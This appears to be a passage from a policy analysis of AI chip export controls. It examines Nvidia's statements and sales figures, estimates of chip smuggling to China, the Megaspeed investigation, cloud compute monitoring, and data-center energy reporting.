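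If the server maker asks all ten customers for proof that they have a data center, it will probably find the front company and lose the sale. It may also have to account to BIS for earlier shipments. If it asks only for the usual paperwork and no red flag appears, it keeps all ten customers. Penalties give it a reason to ask for more, since a civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction and a criminal conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison. But they deter a seller only to the extent that it expects someone to discover the diversion and prove what the seller knew.

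Huang's testimony covers less than the legal test does. He told the committee he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. That could be true of a company that had ignored many warning signs, which is why some lawmakers have accused him of willful blindness. According to Warren's letter, he also said in May 2025 that he saw no evidence of diversion to China. Prosecutors say that $510 million of servers were on their way there during the same few weeks. His statement may have been sincere, because even Super Micro's compliance team allegedly didn't know about the diversion.

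In Nvidia's favor, it inspected Megaspeed and stopped selling to it when it disliked what it found, much as the guidance asks. BIS can remove any doubt about what a company knows by sending it an "is informed" letter, notifying it that it needs a license to ship to a particular customer. Nvidia says it never received such a formal warning about Megaspeed. Megaspeed was also not on the department's list of restricted foreign companies.

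The Commerce Department had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024, and US officials suspect one of its former executives of spying for China. Huang says no one briefed him about her. The government may have known more than the company, and members of both parties now want to know why it did not pass the information on. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee, has asked the department for a list of every "is informed" letter it has sent since January 2025, according to Gioino. Officials sometimes have good reasons to keep quiet, because a warning to the seller can reach the suspect, but a seller who isn't warned may keep shipping.

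A rule that lists the questions every seller must ask would weaken sellers' incentive to stay ignorant about their customers. The November 2026 rule on remote access is a step in this direction, but it lets companies decide how thoroughly to investigate.

### Metadata and content

Cloud providers know much more than chip sellers about how customers use chips, because they have to keep the chips running and bill for them every month, while a seller can't observe a chip after it ships. Heim and colleagues examined the privacy policies of large and small providers, asked some of them what they collect, and found that nearly all of it is metadata, such as who ordered a job, how many chips it used, how long it ran and how much power it drew. Providers normally neither keep nor inspect the content of the job, which includes the customer's code, training data and model settings.

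Some metadata is more trustworthy than the rest. Customers can hardly falsify billing records, because the provider assigns the machines and counts the hours. Power draw and traffic between servers are also fairly reliable. A customer can distort them by changing how its job runs, but doing so will probably slow the job down. Heim and colleagues found that names, addresses, payment details and the internet addresses customers connect from are much easier to fake. BIS's November rule depends on this kind of information, because operators have to know who is behind an account.

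Banks also struggle to learn who really owns their riskiest clients, and sometimes commission intelligence reports to find out. Cloud providers could afford to do this for the few customers that rent thousands of chips. It would be much harder for the many accounts that rent a few dozen chips each, and a group of such accounts can belong to a single reseller.

Cloud providers see metadata but not content partly because of their contracts. They physically control the machines, but promise not to look at customers' data unless they must to keep the cluster healthy or comply with the law. A government could in principle order them to look, but few customers would trust a cloud company that routinely read their code. Confidential computing, a feature of Nvidia's H100 and many newer processors, adds a technical barrier by keeping the customer's code and data in a protected area of the chip that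 the provider cannot read.

The same feature might one day let a developer prove one fact about a job to a regulator, such as that it ran a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues thought this promising in 2024, but nobody had yet fully validated it in commercial use. Without such tools, a provider can tell a regulator roughly how much computing a customer did, but not which model the customer trained, on what data, or whether the model is dangerous.

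### Telling training from other work

Providers may also be able to infer from metadata whether a customer is training a large model or running one for its users. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips process a batch of data, exchange their results and start on the next batch, continuing for weeks. They stay almost equally busy day and night, and they send huge amounts of data to each other but little to the internet. A chatbot's servers are busiest when its users are awake, and they constantly send and receive messages over the internet.

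Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect such measurements already, to improve their services. Researchers have also trained software to classify jobs automatically. The best-known experiment uses measurements that Tang and colleagues published in 2022, from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips in the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster. Weiss and colleagues trained classifiers on these measurements that could tell ten types of AI model apart with up to 95 percent accuracy. Copos and Peisert in 2020, and Köhler and colleagues in 2021, classified scientific and other high-performance computing jobs from power draw alone, and this line of research reached similar accuracy.

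These results are encouraging but indirect. Weiss and colleagues tried to identify the type of model a job involved, not whether the job was training or serving users. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, so the data was tidier than a commercial cluster's would be. The experiments are also several years old, and developers now do a growing part of training by having a model produce many answers and rewarding the good ones. Producing answers is the same kind of computation as serving users, so a classifier could mistake much of such a training run for ordinary use.

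Even a classifier with 95 percent accuracy can be wrong about most of the jobs it flags if the jobs it is looking for are rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are training runs that the law requires someone to report. A classifier that is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds will flag nine or ten of the training runs, along with about 50 of the other 990 jobs. Only about one flag in six will be correct, so a provider that reported every flag to a regulator would mostly be reporting jobs that the law doesn't cover.

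The problem is more manageable for the largest workloads, because few customers rent tens of thousands of chips at once. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask those customers to declare what they are doing, check the declarations with the classifier, and follow up when its result contradicts the declaration or is inconclusive. This would be a small burden for an honest developer, but a dishonest one could try to disguise its training run or split it among several accounts.

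### Did the training run cross the threshold?

For the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, a regulator needs the size of one training run. Consider a provider that rents 10,000 H100s to a developer for 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds. Each chip can perform at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at full speed the cluster would perform 10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 2.592 × 10^6, or about 2.56 × 10^25 operations. No real run achieves that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. The total depends on utilization, the share of peak speed that the developer actually gets:

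| Utilization | Operations in 30 days | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.51 × 10^25 | No |
| 40 percent | 1.03 × 10^25 | Barely |
| 60 percent | 1.54 × 10^25 | Yes |

The provider's bill is the same in all three cases. The run crosses the threshold at 39 percent utilization, which is ordinary; Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for its largest Llama 3 model. A provider with only billing records therefore could not tell whether such a customer had crossed the threshold.

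A cloud provider could use billing data to rule out most of its customers as having reached a threshold of 10^25 operations. Even at full speed, it takes about 3,900 H100s to perform that many operations in 30 days, so anyone who rented fewer for that long stayed below the threshold. Heim and colleagues recommend using billing data this way, to set an upper limit on each customer's computing and identify the few who deserve a closer look.

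To measure how much computation a chip performs, a provider needs readings from the chip itself. The simplest measure of how busy a GPU is gives the share of time it was doing anything, so a chip can appear 100 percent busy while performing 40 percent of its possible operations. More detailed counters on the chip give a more accurate figure, if the provider has access to them. A provider that rents out whole machines and runs no software on them may have to estimate from power draw, which does not rise in proportion to the work done. The provider also has to know the number format, because an H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and a wrong guess could put the estimate off by a factor of two.

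Even a perfect count of operations would not show whether a developer had done a reportable training run, because it may have spent the month on a dozen small experiments and no large run. It may also have split a larger run evenly between two providers, so that neither provider's total would reach the threshold. Heim and colleagues propose that providers record how fast a customer is computing as well as the total, since a cluster big enough for a reportable run can be detected from its first day. Providers would also have to report in a common format, so that a regulator could add their figures together.

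The developer usually knows its chips' utilization, because engineers track a training run's speed closely to avoid wasting expensive chips. It also knows the size of the model and of the training data, which the provider cannot see and which the European Commission's second method of calculation requires. The provider can mainly judge whether the developer's utilization figure is plausible. For example, it would have reason to doubt a claim of 15 percent utilization for a month in which the chips drew close to their maximum power.

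## How reliable the industry's figures are

A cloud provider can compare a developer's claim about chip utilization with the power the chips drew. Officials have fewer ways to check the industry's published figures on sales, smuggling and electricity demand. Several of these figures have misled people badly, though nobody has yet shown that a company was lying. A figure can mislead because the company knows it is false, because the number is correct but its definition leads readers to a wrong conclusion, or because it is an honest guess about something nobody has measured. Officials need to know the reason for an error as well as its size, because fines can deter lies but can't improve an honest guess.

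### Sales by country

Nvidia's accounts showed Singapore as its second-largest market in the fiscal year to January 2025, with $23.7 billion of revenue, or 18 percent of the total. TrendForce, a market research firm, put the share at about 22 percent in one quarter. The figures looked suspicious in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a strong AI model and commentators were asking where its chips had come from.

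The revenue was real, but Nvidia had sorted it by billing address. Nvidia explained in a footnote that customers used Singapore to centralize invoicing and that shipments to Singapore came to less than 2 percent of revenue, or under $2.6 billion. Anyone who took the table to show where chips went overstated Singapore's share at least ninefold.

Nvidia changed its method in the quarter to October 2025. The annual report of February 2026 sorts revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, and Nvidia recalculated the earlier years to match. The same $130.5 billion of sales now looks quite different:

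| Fiscal year to January 2025 | By billing address | By customer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | No separate line |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

The change in method raised China's figure by 46 percent, though no chips moved. If a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore buys servers for a data center in Malaysia, the old method counts the sale as Singaporean and the new one counts it as Chinese. Neither table shows that the chips are in Malaysia, which is what an export investigator would want to know.

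Nvidia said the new method gives a better picture of where its revenue comes from, and for investors it probably does. The method added $7.9 billion to Nvidia's reported Chinese revenue, so the company is unlikely to have chosen it to play down its business there. But the change also removed the line for Singapore while governments were investigating smuggling through that country. Classifying sales by the customer's headquarters can be misleading too, because Nvidia's sales to Super Micro, an American company, count as American even if the finished servers went to China, as prosecutors allege some did.

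Taiwan raises a similar problem because many server assemblers are headquartered there. Nvidia estimates that 76 percent of its data-center revenue from Taiwanese customers in the year to January 2026 came from end customers based in the United States and Europe. Total revenue from Taiwanese customers was $42.3 billion, so up to about $10 billion of data-center sales went to end customers elsewhere, and the report does not break those sales down.

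This is a mild case of misleading definitions, because Nvidia disclosed the definition each time. To write the footnote about Singapore, Nvidia must have known where it shipped its products, so it could also publish revenue by shipping destination, though that would show only where products were first delivered. For now, outsiders have to use other records, as Epoch AI does in a tool that estimates countries' shares of AI computing power from customs data.

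### "No evidence" of diversion

In May 2025, Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and he told Bloomberg much the same on November 20. In a June 2026 letter to Nvidia, published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren compared these statements with the criminal cases.

Some evidence was already public when Huang first spoke. Singapore had charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that the media linked to Nvidia chips, and prosecutors later put the transactions at $390 million. According to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling. The Commerce Department had also reportedly asked Nvidia in 2024 how its products were reaching China. This evidence fell short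 of proof, since charges can fail and smugglers may exaggerate to journalists, but Huang could have said that Nvidia knew of the reports and could not confirm them.

By November the statement was harder to defend. On the day Huang repeated it, the Justice Department announced arrests in a case about Nvidia chips sent to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In December the department announced another case, involving $160 million of completed and attempted exports of H100 and H200 chips. The indictment of three men linked to Super Micro followed in March 2026.

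Huang changed his position under oath. After his House interview on December 1, 2026, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang now agreed that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, as Gioino reports. Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee the same. In her opening statement, Warren accused him of lying to the public and to investors (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). "It was not a lie," Huang replied, adding that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips, as Mollman reports. His reply addressed only one of the customers covered by his 2025 statements, which had been about all of them.

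The statements were wrong, but it is unclear whether Huang knew that. He could plausibly have been unaware in May 2025, but this is less plausible for November, when Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed because of what its inspectors saw. Warren asked Nvidia in a letter what records its board's audit committee had received in support of the "no evidence" claims. Those records would do much to establish what Huang knew. The public evidence supports a lesser charge, that he spoke confidently about something Nvidia had not measured.

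Another of Huang's claims is misleading in a different way. In April 2026 he said that Nvidia's market share in China had "dropped to zero". In the fiscal year to January 2026, Nvidia took in $19.7 billion from customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong. Both can be true, because the revenue includes graphics cards and other products, and part of it came before the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip designed for China, in April 2025. But market share measures sales, so Nvidia's share could be zero even if large numbers of its smuggled chips were training Chinese models.

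### Estimates of smuggled chips

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from the cases they know about. Their results are far apart, partly because they measure different things:

| Source | What it covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) |
| Financial Times | Chips smuggled from April to July 2025 | More than $1 billion |
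| ChinaTalk | Computing power smuggled through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Computing power smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Culper Research | All Chinese demand for Nvidia's computing products, fiscal year to January 2026 | More than 20 percent of Nvidia's compute revenue |

CNAS modeled two ways of getting chips into China. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in other countries. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company, order large volumes through it and send part of each order to China. The researchers gave each unknown, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, a range of plausible values, then ran the model many times with values drawn at random. They also found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers'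 claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable.

The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* draws on pictures and videos of servers for sale and on conversations with distributors, one of whom compared the trade to a seafood market with "no shortage". This is good evidence that a market exists but weaker evidence of its size, because sellers like to exaggerate their stock.

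The most detailed attempt is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates the same quantity from both ends. On the export side, it counts about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing. The Super Micro case and the chips that journalists could not account for at Megaspeed make up nearly nine-tenths of that computing power. Huang disputes the Megaspeed case, and Epoch AI's range for it starts at zero.

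The researchers then had to guess how much smuggling investigators and journalists detect. They assumed between 10 and 80 percent, most likely about 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This guess affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total smuggled would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 1.5 million at 10 percent.

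On the import side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handles. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and, following CNAS, 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per year. The lowest values give about 7,800 chips and the highest give 1.8 million. Those extremes are unlikely, but they show how much uncertainty grows when two uncertain numbers are multiplied.

The export side gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the import side about 700,000. Epoch AI then averaged the two sets of simulations, which narrowed the range. However, the two sides are not fully independent, because several of the same cases appear on both, and the Financial Times may have seen some of the servers in the Super Micro indictment. The true range is therefore probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

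The estimates also differ because they use different units. Epoch AI counts the roughly 80,000 chips in the Super Micro case as 141,000 H100-equivalents because it assumes that half were newer B200s. Measured in chips, its estimate for 2024 is 169,000, close to the CNAS figure.

Culper Research, a firm that profits if Nvidia's share price falls, published *NVIDIA (NVDA): The China Problem* in May 2026. Nvidia's compute revenue for the year was $162.4 billion, so Culper's figure of 20 percent of that revenue is more than $32 billion. Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved 280,000 chips in 2025, which would have cost about $9 billion at the roughly $31,000 per chip implied by the Super Micro case. Most of the gap is probably there because Culper also counts sales to Southeast Asian companies that serve Chinese customers, and renting to such customers was generally legal until November 2026. Culper's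 motive is a reason to distrust its conclusions, but much of its evidence comes from other people. Bollwerk's commentary, *Reading the Culper Research Short Report on NVIDIA*, points to the federal indictment and to company accounts filed in Singapore.

Trade statistics offer a check that depends much less on journalists or smugglers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the $3.2 billion difference were all AI servers at the same price per chip, it would represent about 100,000 chips. Malaysia is only one route into China, so that number would be consistent with a total in the hundreds of thousands. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, also used Chinese government records and trade data to trace three routes by which restricted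 Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users.

Large-scale smuggling is therefore close to certain, but nobody knows its size to within a factor of five. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power, and its upper limit is that they provide most of it. Better modeling won't reduce this uncertainty much, but Nvidia's shipment and repair records might, if investigators could compare them with what they find in data centers.

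### Data-center power

A developer that wants one 500-megawatt campus may ask three utilities for a connection, to see which can supply it first. Each utility adds 500 megawatts to its forecast, and a planner who totals the forecasts gets 1,500 megawatts for a campus that will use 500. Every application is truthful, but the forecasts treat each request as a plan. Outsiders can rarely remove the duplicates because utilities usually keep applicants' names confidential.

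Companies also tend to file more requests for power when requests are cheap. In July 2025, Ohio's regulators decided that new large data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio would have to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they requested, whether or not they used it. Requests in the utility's queue then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of that drop may have been real projects moving to another state rather than duplicates being withdrawn, but more than half of the requested power depended on requests costing little. Texas passed a law the same year that makes large customers disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, but it doesn't require them to disclose requests in other states, such as Ohio.

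Announced figures also overstate existing capacity, because they usually give a project's capacity when complete. In September 2025, OpenAI and Nvidia announced a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of data centers, but they expected the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026, at least nine months later. A letter of intent also leaves the companies free to build less. Finding out what has been built requires satellite images or meter readings.

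Forecasters can avoid counting the same data center more than once by starting from equipment shipments, because each server ships to only one place. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) used planned shipments of computing equipment, the power each type of device draws and simulations of cooling. They estimate that data centers could use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of about 74 gigawatts. That would be 11.8 percent of US electricity, with scenarios ranging from 9.5 to 15.3 percent. The method depends on manufacturers' and buyers' expectations about shipments, which can change.

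The United States has no reliable starting point for forecasting data centers' energy use. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, acknowledges that no source comprehensively measures how much energy data centers use, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). In March 2026, the agency began three trial surveys, one in Texas, one in Washington state, and the third covering Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies in these places and asked each about the energy use of at least one data center.

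Answers in the trials were voluntary because EIA ran them under a fast-track approval that allows only voluntary questions, as it explained in a letter to Senator Warren. A company with 20 data centers could report only its most efficient one. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that the trials covered only a fraction of the country's data centers. EIA planned to finish the trials by the end of September, but Voltgrid News had found no published results by late November.

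Companies do not always answer government surveys. When a Texas state agency asked data centers about their water use, fewer than a third of the companies responded (Martinez 2026, *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*). Kearney reported for Reuters that the EIA used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners in 2024 and stopped after two of them sued.

On November 27, 2026, the EIA proposed a full annual survey of every US data center designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment. The agency expects about 1,400 responses, at a total cost to the companies of about $1.2 million a year. It plans to run the first survey in 2027 and is taking comments until January 26. The notice does not list the questions or specify whether companies must answer, although the agency had told senators in April that it was planning a mandatory survey. Given what happened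 in Texas, the usefulness of the results will depend largely on whether companies are required to answer.

Utilities may become a second source, since they can read their meters whether or not a data center answers a questionnaire. Congress passed a bill on December 1 that requires the EIA to add computing sites to a form that utilities already complete, and federal regulators have approved a proposal for utilities to list customers that draw 50 megawatts or more, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

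Export officials would gain little from the survey. BIS's rule on remote access begins to apply at about one megawatt, but it concerns data centers abroad. The EIA would also collect the answers under a statistical confidentiality law and publish only totals, and it could not give an individual company's answers to an enforcement agency.

### Audits, penalties and outsiders' mistakes

The financial accounts of Nvidia and its competitors face far more scrutiny than any think tank's estimate. An outside auditor examines the accounts, and the chief executive must certify them. In the United States, an executive who willfully certifies a false report risks up to 20 years in prison, a much harsher consequence than the embarrassment a researcher risks by overestimating chip smuggling.

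The argument is strong for total revenue and weaker for how a company divides that revenue. Nvidia chooses how to define revenue from China, and an auditor can check that it applied the definition correctly, so $17.1 billion and $25.0 billion can both be acceptable figures for the same year.

In 2022 Nvidia paid $5.5 million to settle findings by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had failed to tell investors how much cryptocurrency mining was driving the growth of its gaming business in its 2018 fiscal year. Miners were buying graphics cards made for gamers, so the revenue figure was correct but gave a false impression of who the customers were. Nvidia neither admitted nor denied the findings. The payment equaled about five hours of its fiscal 2018 revenue, too little to deter a company of its size. Shareholder lawsuits over similar statements were still open in February 2026,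 and Nvidia had set aside no money for them because it did not think a loss was probable.

Outsiders have made mistakes too. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) estimated that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. CNAS's median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024 was 140,000. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which added about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent, to its world total (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026). That error was larger than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power ever smuggled into China.

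A study of energy use changed even more between its draft and its published version. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) first estimated that 403 large data centers used at least 2.1 percent of US electricity and caused more than 52 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions in a year. The published version gave 82 terawatt-hours, or 1.8 percent, and about 25.7 million tons, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers Used 1.8% of Electricity in 2024-25* (2026). In the draft, the data centers' electricity was 52 percent more carbon-intensive than the national average of 369 grams per kilowatt-hour. The published figures work out to about 313 grams, below that average. The two versions may define attributable emissions differently, but policymakers would draw opposite conclusions from them about whether the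 data centers' electricity is more carbon-intensive than average.

These mistakes are a reason not to assume that independent figures are better. But they are easier to find because the researchers published their methods or a record of their corrections. Nvidia does not publish the calculation behind its 76 percent figure for Taiwanese customers, so an error in it could go unnoticed for years.

### What makes a figure trustworthy

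In February 2026, Nvidia reported that it had earned no revenue from H200 chips licensed for sale to China, and about $60 million from licensed H20s. The H200 figure is about as reliable as a company's figure gets. Its definition is fixed, because a license names the chip and the customer, and Nvidia published it in an annual report, where a false statement can lead to prosecution. It also has a second source. The day before the report, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

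A second source is useful only if it has its own information, so ten news articles that quote the same distributor amount to one source. The official may have been repeating what Nvidia had told the department. But the government could count the chips itself, because the licenses require them to be inspected in the United States before they go to China.

A figure's definition has to stay the same from year to year, or the publisher has to recalculate the old figures when it changes, as Nvidia did for its sales by country. The definition also has to match the question the figure is used to answer. The H200 figure is probably exact, but it covers only licensed sales, so it can't be used to work out how many H200s are in China.

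Penalties are hard to get right, because fining only wrong answers gives companies another reason to stay ignorant. Statistical agencies instead promise not to use a company's answers against it, which removes much of the reason to lie. An enforcement agency can't make that promise and still do its job, so a government may need to collect some figures twice, once for statistics and once for enforcement.

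The total that foreign data centers must calculate under BIS's November 2026 rule meets only part of this standard. The rule fixes the unit and penalizes false answers, but there is no independent second source. Nvidia's customer lists would not qualify, because the data centers supply that information too. Payment records from the customers' banks would be better.

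## Whether companies shape what governments can see

During the US investigation of Megaspeed, Nvidia gave officials a count of the chips that the Singaporean company had bought through server makers. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found the count was 50,000 chips short. At about $31,000 per chip, the price in the Super Micro case, the uncounted chips would be worth about $1.5 billion. The error may have been honest, because Nvidia estimates much of what it knows about indirect customers, but any official who relied on the count would also have underestimated how many chips Megaspeed had bought.

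Companies can affect official knowledge in this way without meaning to, so intent is hard to prove. Political scientists have a similar problem proving regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Daniel Carpenter argued in 2014 that anyone who alleges capture should show that policy moved from the public interest toward the industry's, that the industry intended the change, and that it did something that could plausibly have caused it. Applied to information, his test would require evidence that officials learned less than they otherwise would have and that a company acted to bring this about.

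### How a company could limit official knowledge

A company can limit what officials learn when it decides what to record. Under US export rules, the seller judges whether a sale needs a license, which can depend on who owns the buyer. Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, was the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state-backed investors, until the two separated in 2023. Nvidia's compliance team concluded that Megaspeed was "wholly owned and operated by a company based and headquartered outside China", according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). Nvidia therefore saw no need for a license, and BIS received no application naming the buyer and the intended use.

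Nvidia may have been right about who owned Megaspeed. Corporate records list Megaspeed's owner as a shell company belonging to its Singaporean director. But a reporter who went to the shell company's address found an accounting firm whose staff did not know how to reach him. Aaron Bartnick, a technology security official under President Biden, told The New York Times that Megaspeed's ownership claims were among "many red flags". Nvidia officials said they had seen none. Whoever is right, whether the government heard about the sales in advance depended on Nvidia's view of who owned Megaspeed.

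A company that owns the measuring tool can choose which machines the tool covers and who receives the data. Nvidia makes these choices for Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data-center chips. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has used them to withhold information from officials, though the service is still new.

Trade-secret claims can keep residents and other public bodies from seeing information that a government already holds. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, supplies water to Google's data centers there, so it had records of how much they used. When The Oregonian newspaper asked for those records in 2021, the city sued to keep them confidential, arguing that they were Google's trade secrets. Google paid the city's legal costs. The city dropped the case in December 2022 and released the figures, which showed that the data centers had used about 355 million gallons in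 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total.

Companies also lobby over what they will have to report. The chip industry has opposed the Chip Security Act, and in 2024 a lawsuit by cryptocurrency miners ended a federal survey of their electricity use. Both disputes were public, so companies and officials could defend their positions. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, of lobbying against another bill, the GAIN AI Act. That bill was mainly about giving American buyers priority for chips, so her accusation is weak evidence of lobbying over reporting.

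A company's access to officials is much easier to show than what the company gains from it. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reports that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has "unusual influence" with the Trump administration. In December 2025 he met privately with Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee, according to Fortune (2025). Senator Warren complained in a statement published by the committee (2026) that he had declined to testify at a public hearing in June 2026 but had attended a private dinner with Senate Republicans. None of this shows that an official ignored evidence for his sake. BIS told Axios in July 2026 that it was investigating possible export violations involving Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so his access had not prevented investigations involving Nvidia's products.

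### The official account of the Megaspeed case

The Megaspeed investigation is the best-known case in which access may have affected what officials could learn. According to the main official account, a joint statement from the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice on November 16, 2026, the inquiry began in 2024 and the request for Nvidia's sales records came in May 2025.

In June 2025, the month Nvidia blocked sales to Megaspeed, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials carried out an end-use check at the company. The agents also interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

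The two departments issued the statement partly to correct what they called inaccurate information in public reporting, but they did not specify what was inaccurate. They also did not say when or why the Justice Department took over, or mention any contact between Nvidia's lawyers and senior officials.

### How much Megaspeed bought

Reports of Megaspeed's purchases range from less than $1 billion to almost $5 billion, mainly because they cover different periods:

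| Period | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Late June to about September 2024 | About $1 billion | Nvidia technology for Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary |
| The next nine months | Roughly $1 billion more | The same |
| November 2025 | About $787 million | At least 17,544 GB300 chips imported into Malaysia |
| June 2024 to February 2026 | At least $4.8 billion | Equipment containing Nvidia technology |

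The first two figures come from trade records that The New York Times reviewed, and the third from Malaysian records that Bloomberg reviewed. The total appears in *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) by YAC News, a little-known outlet that cites trade records through another publication.

The first three amounts add up to about $2.8 billion, about $2 billion less than the total. Some of the remaining equipment may have arrived in the other months after June 2025, and the total may also include products or shipments that the earlier count left out. The figures are therefore compatible, and $4.8 billion is the best available minimum for the whole period.

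The November 2025 imports are the most awkward for Nvidia because they came five months after it blocked Megaspeed. Megaspeed's chip shipments had stopped by late July, according to the trade records. Nvidia says the block is still in place and the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components. But 17,544 new chips are far more than a normal supply of spare parts.

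The chips probably came from another company. Most of Megaspeed's early purchases came from Aivres, a server maker in California. The business-data firm WireScreen identifies Aivres as a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under US sanctions. Legal experts told The New York Times that Aivres could still buy Nvidia chips freely because it is based in the United States. Nvidia can block its own shipments to Megaspeed, but a server maker that already has the chips can still ship them. Nvidia could ask its partners to stop too, but it would depend on them to comply.

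Indirect purchases could also explain Nvidia's low count, since its invoices would name Aivres as the customer. The customs records were more informative in this case. One from June 2024 lists $25.4 million of servers with Nvidia H800 chips, sent from Aivres to Megaspeed's subsidiary, and gives the subsidiary's address. Reporters who went there found a run-down storefront with a construction company's sign. They had bought the records from a commercial trade-data service, so officials could have bought them too, without asking Nvidia.

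### What unnamed officials add

BIS had reason to suspect Megaspeed long before it asked for Nvidia's records. In September 2024, a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes, three unnamed people told The New York Times. Unopened equipment is suspicious because a buyer can show it to an inspector and then ship it elsewhere. The same people said US officials then told Nvidia, Singapore and Malaysia about their concerns, but had no conclusive evidence that chips had gone to China.

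Nvidia's lawyers contacted the government in the summer of 2025, though most of what is known about this also comes from unnamed sources. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and asked whether the bureau had played a part in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. In August, Teter emailed the agents on the case, saying Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, according to Stanciuc. A Commerce official said Kessler told the agents to keep handling the case strictly by the book.

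Some weeks after Teter's call, investigators were instructed to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler. They were also ordered not to name Megaspeed in external communications. YAC News reports that the department has not said who gave the instruction, under what authority, or whether either order affected the case.

Agencies can have good reasons to route contact with a company through one person, such as preventing agents from revealing too much. Here, though, that person was a political appointee who had spoken to the company's lawyer about the investigation. Agents would apparently have needed his approval to ask Nvidia to explain its short count. Nobody has shown that he refused such a request, so it is unclear whether the instruction kept any information from investigators.

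The parties deny that anything improper happened. Nvidia says Teter contacted the department to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments. A Commerce official said Kessler did not direct agents to share information with Nvidia. Kessler did not answer reporters' questions about the instruction, but a BIS spokesman said the bureau conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book". Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

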